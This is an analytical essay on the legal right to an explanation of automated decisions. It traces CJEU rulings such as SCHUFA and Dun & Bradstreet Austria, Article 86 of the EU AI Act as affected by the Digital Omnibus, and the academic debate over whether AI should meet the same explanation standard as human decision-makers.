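In the 21 November version, Doshi-Velez and colleagues cited Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell to support their view that counterfactuals are central to explanation. Both groups thought that a company could explain a decision while keeping its model secret, but they tested explanations differently. A counterfactual is true if one altered application gets the promised result, whereas the Harvard group's rule has to match the system for every small change to the original application. The Harvard test is harder to pass, and more useful to a court that suspects the company of picking a convenient example. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell were mainly trying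 to help individuals understand a decision, contest it or do better next time. They recommended that companies offer counterfactuals, though they did not claim that the GDPR required it.

### What the Court of Justice decided

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. If the court had accepted this, she would have had nobody to ask how the score was calculated, since the bank didn't know.

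The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This weakened one of the sceptics' points, that human involvement would usually put a decision outside Article 22. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, the judgment did not settle how much information the person can demand.

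The CJEU settled much of that in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The credit agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and cited trade secrecy when the Austrian data protection authority ordered it to tell her more. Yet the score it sent her showed very good credit standing.

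The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. Like Selbst and Powles, it reasoned largely from purpose, saying that people must understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it. It used Recital 71 to support this reading. The ruling went against Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi on whether the right exists.

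The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", however complex they are. It also cannot just send a complicated formula or describe every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court said that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is similar to the Harvard group's second question, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, though the Court only permits such counterfactual explanations and does not require them.

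The Court also wants people to understand which of their personal data the company used. That could matter to the invented applicant, whose lender can truthfully tell her to earn $2,000 more without mentioning that it also used her postcode. A national court might accept that answer if it followed the paragraph on changed data, but should not if it emphasised the paragraph on which data were used. The paper's minimum, an answer to any one of its three questions, looks too low for Europe, because a list of factors alone would not explain how the company applied them.

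On trade secrets, the judgment partly supports Doshi-Velez and colleagues. If a formula isn't an adequate explanation, companies will seldom have to give one to a customer. But the Court requires a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, is unlawful.

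CK's case also shows why somebody may need to check an explanation against the assessment itself. The information the agency sent her implied that she was creditworthy, but the actual assessment was the opposite. In the Harvard paper's terms, the explanation failed on the original application, before anyone changed an input. CK could see the contradiction but could not rerun the assessment to find the cause. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she would need the formula, the values it assigned to her and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU did not give her all of that, but it required the agency to explain the discrepancy.

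The judgment cites neither the Harvard paper nor the work on counterfactuals. It bases its account of a good explanation on the GDPR, the court's own earlier cases, the Advocate General's opinion and guidelines that European regulators finalised in 2018. The case also supports some of Edwards and Veale's pessimism. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019 in a dispute over a €10 phone contract, and more than five years later she was still trying to enforce that ruling.

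### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act contains an explicit right to explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include hiring, education and credit scoring. As Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* sets out, the organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the right does not cover safety components in infrastructure such as road traffic and electricity supply.

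The "main elements" in Article 86 resemble the main factors in the Harvard group's first question, but the article doesn't mention what would have changed the result. It improves on the GDPR by also covering decisions made by a human who relied on the system's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 86*, so people will still use the GDPR for fully automated decisions.

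AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, warns that operators may use the Act's exceptions to argue that their systems aren't high-risk, in which case they would owe no explanation. The European consumer organisation BEUC says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it successfully called for the article. There is no comparable evidence that the Harvard paper influenced it.

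Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force a week earlier, on 27 July, and Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that it postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027. But the text of the omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, with a later date of August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which kept its original date.

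Hardly anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the omnibus postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027. The transitional rule in Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. As amended, it exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts every credit-scoring system now in use until it is significantly redesigned. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case. An applicant refused credit could reply that the preamble describes this grace period as relief for providers, but the article's wording covers the whole Act.

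Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, identified two requests for the CJEU to interpret Article 86, and wrote in May, before the omnibus passed, that neither could yet succeed under that article. In one, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), a Sofia court asks whether a mobile phone customer may learn which elements and parameters produced her automated bills. Besides timing, that request faces the difficulty that phone billing doesn't obviously fit any of the Act's high-risk categories.

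The omnibus made one change that Doshi-Velez and colleagues had wanted in American law, by allowing companies to use protected data to test for proxies. The new Article 4a lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must not pass the data on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the omnibus extends this permission beyond high-risk systems but does not require such tests outside that category.

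The omnibus did not amend Article 22 of the GDPR, but a separate proposal, which the Commission published in November 2025 as part of the same package, would recast the article as a list of circumstances in which companies may take fully automated decisions. It would also let companies rely on the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported in May 2026 that the European Parliament was still working on the proposal. The courts may also change the article's scope. MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025) describes a case in which an Austrian court has asked the CJEU whether an online shop takes an automated decision when it uses a credit score to stop a customer from paying in instalments.

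## Should AI be held to the same standard as people?

After CK was refused a phone contract, she could demand an explanation because a machine had assessed her credit. If an employee had read her file and turned her down, the same provision of the GDPR would have given her no such right. European data protection law therefore requires more of AI than of people. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended starting with the same standard for both, so that an AI system would have to explain a decision whenever the law would require a person to.

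"Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation" argues for holding AI to the same standard of explanation as people, for two reasons. Under a weaker standard, a lender that must explain its decisions to customers could avoid doing so by handing those decisions to software. Under a stricter one, developers would have to pay for explanations that the law has no use for. For example, if a toaster's maker had to build in an explanation of why the bread seemed ready, it might drop the smart toasting feature because of the engineering or legal risk. For a loan system, the paper considers the expense and even slightly lower accuracy acceptable, because somebody could then check that the system didn't discriminate.

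The recommendation was provisional, and the group wanted the role of explanation reviewed as the technology changed. They had little data on what explanations would cost, but assumed the cost would be significant in at least some cases and justified in only some of those.

Human law is an awkward model to copy, though, because "Accountability of AI Under the Law" itself concludes that duties to explain depend partly on historical accident. Holding AI to the same standard would carry those accidents over. American lenders must give reasons for denying credit because Congress required it in the 1970s. American employers usually don't have to give reasons for rejecting a job applicant, so a hiring algorithm wouldn't have to either until somebody produced evidence of discrimination. The best defence of the paper's recommendation is that legislators can still fix such gaps, for people and machines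 together.

### How people and AI differ as explainers

Whether to require an explanation depends partly on the decision, including how much is at stake, what social norms apply and whether the explanation will help with future decisions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues expected these factors to stay the same when software replaces a person. Other factors depend on the decision-maker, and on these they found that people and AI each have advantages.

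A doctor who doesn't explain a diagnosis when she makes it can still give her reasons later if the patient sues. The law can therefore wait until someone asks for an explanation before weighing whether it is worth the trouble. Many medical providers require doctors to take notes so that they can explain their decisions later, but "Accountability of AI Under the Law" treats such requirements as exceptional. The designer of an AI system, by contrast, has to decide in advance what the system will record. Recording nothing saves storage and protects privacy, but then nobody can reconstruct the system's decisions afterwards.

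If the designer plans for an AI system to store its decisions, the records are exact. A doctor explaining a decision may misremember it, or may shade her account because she worries about what her colleagues will think. An investigator who reruns a stored decision avoids both problems. "Accountability of AI Under the Law" concludes that AI doesn't need the kind of protection from having to explain decisions that the law gives to juries.

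That conclusion goes a little too far. Public pressure doesn't affect software directly, but the law also protects juries for the sake of speed and confidence in verdicts, and those reasons would apply to a machine that decided cases. Public pressure can also affect software through its owners, since a company can retrain its model after bad publicity.

Holding software to the same standard of explanation as people also requires companies to keep more records. Suppose a company makes 100,000 decisions a year and 50 of them end in a dispute. If employees made the decisions, the company can ask them about those 50 afterwards. If software made them, the company needs to have stored the inputs for all 100,000, because it couldn't have known which 50 would be disputed.

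### What explanations cost

Building an explanation system takes staff and computing power, which is a greater burden for small companies. The group worried more about accuracy. A system that has to be explainable may reject a good solution because nobody can reduce it to a few factors people can understand. The person in charge may also choose a worse answer that is easier to defend in court. The group thought this would be counterproductive, since one attraction of AI is that it finds patterns people miss.

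This worry about accuracy is in tension with the group's claim that outsiders can explain a system by probing it. Probing a finished model doesn't change it, so it can't make the model less accurate. Accuracy can fall if the law requires a short rule to fit nearly every decision, because the designer may have to simplify the model until one does. The group's allowance for a few unexplained decisions would reduce the need to simplify.

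It is also unclear how much accuracy designers would lose. Selbst and Barocas call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability conventional wisdom, and note that researchers have criticised it for lacking a rigorous definition of interpretability and empirical support. Penalising complexity during training can improve both accuracy and interpretability, because it makes a model less likely to fit quirks of its training data. But lenders and insurers have for decades used few inputs and simple methods so that they could explain their models, and Selbst and Barocas think they may have lost some accuracy as a result.

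### Statistical evidence and proofs

Explanation isn't the only way to hold a system to account. Suppose an explainable model misdiagnoses 60 patients in every 1,000 and an unexplainable one misdiagnoses 40. Requiring explanations would lead to 20 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Doshi-Velez and colleagues might prefer the unexplainable model here and monitor its results to make sure that the errors don't fall mainly on a protected group or repeatedly on the same people.

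Statistical evidence of this kind can justify or count against a system without explaining any single decision. The paper's examples include an automatic landing system that has fewer safety incidents than human pilots and a diagnostic tool that reduces mortality. Statistics can also reveal discrimination that is invisible in individual cases. One refusal by the hypothetical lender proves little, but comparing its average deductions for black applicants and for others shows a clear gap.

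This approach works best when people can fully define a good outcome and can accept waiting for some bad ones to happen. It also suits strict liability, where nobody needs to know why the harm occurred. But it can't establish whether the lender wronged a particular applicant, which is often what a court has to decide.

Theoretical guarantees are proofs that a system has a certain property. People trust encryption because of such proofs, and they can trust a lottery with a fair procedure even though nobody can fully explain why a certain number came up. The group called these guarantees a form of perfect accountability. "Perfect" is too strong, because proofs about encryption usually assume that some mathematical problem is hard to solve, and a proof about a design doesn't rule out a bug in the program. The bigger limitation, which the group acknowledged, is that someone must first specify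 the problem completely. For example, nobody can define a good custody decision precisely enough to prove that a system will reach one.

Explanation is most useful for the problems that remain, where the objectives are unclear or the inputs may be wrong. The first two versions of the paper contradict each other on when to avoid it. In a table comparing the three approaches, the first version lists explanation as poorly suited to situations in which other forms of accountability "are possible", while the second has "are not possible". The first version's wording fits the argument better. Explanation takes resources, so it makes sense to skip it where statistics or a proof would be enough, but not where there is no alternative.

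### The argument over a double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (2018), John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan defended a position close to the Harvard recommendation, though they were addressing regulatory proposals in general rather than the Harvard paper. They worried that regulators were holding AI to an unrealistically high standard, possibly from overestimating how transparent people are. They reviewed evidence that much human decision-making is opaque, and argued that at least some proposals for explainable AI would set a higher standard than is necessary or helpful. People justify their actions by citing their beliefs and aims, without describing their brains, and Zerilli and his co-authors wanted algorithms to be explained at the same level.

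Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh also discussed the wider view, but took the opposite side, in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making: For a Double Standard of Transparency* (2022). They argued that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in two kinds of situations, and applied their argument to automated transport.

A road accident is a good test of the disagreement. If a driver hits a cyclist at dusk and says he didn't see her, other people will understand, because they know what it is like to drive in poor light. If a self-driving car hits her, learning that the system didn't detect a cyclist is much less helpful. Few people have an intuitive sense of what confuses its sensors, and thousands of other cars may be running the same software. Investigators will want to know how the detection system works in general, which is transparency in the paper's terms.

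When one fault can repeat across many decisions, there is a good argument for demanding more of AI than of people. This doesn't defeat the paper's recommendation, which concerns the explanations that the law already requires of people. "Accountability of AI Under the Law" also expects that the law might eventually demand more of AI in some situations and more of people in others. Investigators have long treated machines differently from their operators, since they can take a crashed car's brakes apart but must rely on the driver's account.

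### Describing a decision and justifying it

Selbst and Barocas respond directly to the Harvard paper, discussing its definition of an explanation and including its three questions among the ways to explain a single outcome. They restate the second question as what minimum change would have switched the outcome, which is closer to the counterfactual method of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell than to the Harvard group's wording. They object that an accurate description of how a system reached a decision doesn't show that the method was a good one.

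People usually fill this gap with intuition. Selbst and Barocas discuss a model trained to predict complications from pneumonia, which associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone who knew a little about asthma could see that something was wrong. The asthma patients in the data had done better because they went to hospital sooner and were treated faster there. But if the model had relied on skin cancer instead, even an expert might not have known whether this was a fluke or a discovery.

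Intuition can also make a weak story convincing. In another well-known example, researchers found that a model distinguished wolves from huskies largely by whether there was snow in the background. Selbst and Barocas admit that, while writing, they disagreed about which animal appeared in the snow until they looked it up. They suggest that the story would have been just as compelling with the animals swapped.

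The Harvard group partly invited this criticism. In the Berkman Klein Center's announcement, Kortz defined an explanation as "a reason or justification for a specific decision", which combines the two things Selbst and Barocas want to keep apart. Still, a court often needs only a description, because the law already determines which reasons are acceptable. If reversing an applicant's gender changes a lender's decision, the court needn't consider whether gender is a sensible predictor of repayment, since the law forbids lenders to use it.

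The objection is much stronger where no rule settles which factors are acceptable, as with the age of an applicant's car. In those cases, Selbst and Barocas recommend examining how people developed the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. A company could then justify an odd-looking rule by documenting the care it took.

The Harvard paper's own example of agencies, which must explain more when they adopt a policy than when they apply it, gives some support for this. A trained scoring model is more like a policy than a single decision, because it determines in advance how the lender will treat every applicant. If the same standard applied to people and AI, a public agency that adopted such a model might have to explain the model as a whole, which local explanations would not do, however many the agency gave.

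### Explanations for officials and judges

Strandburg's *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019) is about this stage, when institutions choose their decision criteria. It cites the Harvard paper only in a footnote, among works on accountability to the public, so it extends the discussion more than it answers the paper. Strandburg argues that the person affected by a decision is just one of several people who need an explanation. In a large institution, some people set the goals, others turn them into criteria, others apply the criteria to individual cases, and reviewers check the results. They all rely on explanations from one another.

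According to Strandburg, an official can apply a fixed blood alcohol limit without understanding the basis for it, but a judge who is free to depart from a recommended sentence needs to know the basis for the recommendation to decide sensibly whether to do so. If the recommendation comes from an inscrutable tool, she can't tell whether the tool has already accounted for the defendant's circumstances. The people who write the criteria can read a draft rule and imagine cases in which it would go wrong, but they can't do this with a model that nobody can interpret. An institution could therefore give each affected person the same explanation as before and still leave its own staff unable to do their jobs properly.

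Deeks (2019), in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, expects judges to play a large part in deciding who gets which explanation. She cites the Harvard paper on the costs of explanation and for its view that the role of explanation needs periodic review. She proposes that courts conduct this review case by case, building a "common law" of explainable AI suited to different audiences and areas of law. If judges demanded explanations of the algorithms agencies use, agencies would presumably start preparing those explanations before anyone sued.

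This is a practical way to keep the standard up to date. But judges can rule only when somebody brings a case, so legislators or regulators would still have to deal with record-keeping in advance.

### Doubts about explanation itself

In *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), Hofit Wasserman Rozen, Niva Elkin-Koren and Ran Gilad-Bachrach argue that a right to an explanation from AI could sometimes do people more harm than good. Their argument is about such rights in general. They identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: improving the decision, supporting due process, confirming that a human being used judgement, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. They argue that the first three depend on how having to give reasons affects the human who gives them. A judge who can't find a good reason for a ruling may change it, but a tool that explains a decision afterwards has no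 such effect. Such tools are good at getting people to accept a decision, which serves the fourth purpose but is dangerous if the decision is bad.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues recognised that having to explain a decision can change it, but their argument relied more on detecting mistakes and compensating people for them. An explanation produced afterwards can still help with both if it is faithful. The criticism therefore shows that equal explanations don't bring equal benefits, but not that the explanations are worthless.

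Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, doubt even that more modest use. They argue that because the prevailing tools produce explanations after the fact, those explanations can't guide people's plans, reveal the actual reasons for a decision or support judgements such as blame. They call explainable AI "fool's gold" and want policymakers to face the trade-offs openly, including the possibility that a model people can understand will be less accurate.

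Babic and Cohen criticize a broad trend, but their criticism also applies to the Harvard proposal for separate explanation systems. The proposal's best defense is its test of faithfulness, because a rule that passes it gives true information about the AI system, however the system works internally. That information would help a court decide whether gender affected a refusal, but it is less useful for assigning blame, which often depends on what somebody knew or intended. To find that out, the court would have to question the people who built the system or chose to use it.

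### Use of the paper and the authors' later work

The clearest evidence that people used the paper comes from universities. Law review articles, including those by Deeks, Strandburg, and Selbst and Barocas, cited it within two years. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also list it as a contribution to the 2018 Privacy Law Scholars Conference.

Students had to read the whole paper that autumn, according to H2O's *Regulating Online Conduct* (2018), a reading list on Harvard's open casebook platform. Teachers assigned it again in 2019. Two Harvard Law School reading groups later had it on their lists, a first-year group in H2O's *Regulating Digital Technology* (2020) and another group in H2O's *Regulating Online Conduct* (2021). Most of the paper's authors worked at Harvard, so these lists are better evidence that it was useful for teaching than that it had wide influence.

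FinRegLab, a nonprofit that studies technology and financial regulation, included the paper in its online collection with a summary of the recommendation. This makes the paper available to people who work on credit policy, but it doesn't mean FinRegLab has adopted the recommendation.

Doshi-Velez's later research has tested some of the assumptions behind the 2017 view. She co-wrote *How Machine-Learning Recommendations Influence Clinician Treatment Selections* (2021), a study led by Maia Jacobs in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. The recommendations didn't significantly improve their choices overall. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a brief, easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately than they did on their own. The study concerned advice to professionals, not reasons given to a court or a refused customer, but it suggests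 that an explanation may not help people catch a system's mistakes.

In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023), Doshi-Velez, Xudong Shen and colleagues turned to the broader problem of how far experts can check whether an AI system meets regulatory requirements. They took two checklists that public bodies can use when buying AI systems and sorted the requirements into those experts can already check, those that need new technical methods, and those computer scientists can't settle without help from other fields. Explaining individual decisions was now one task among several, alongside checking the training data, monitoring the system in use and protecting privacy.
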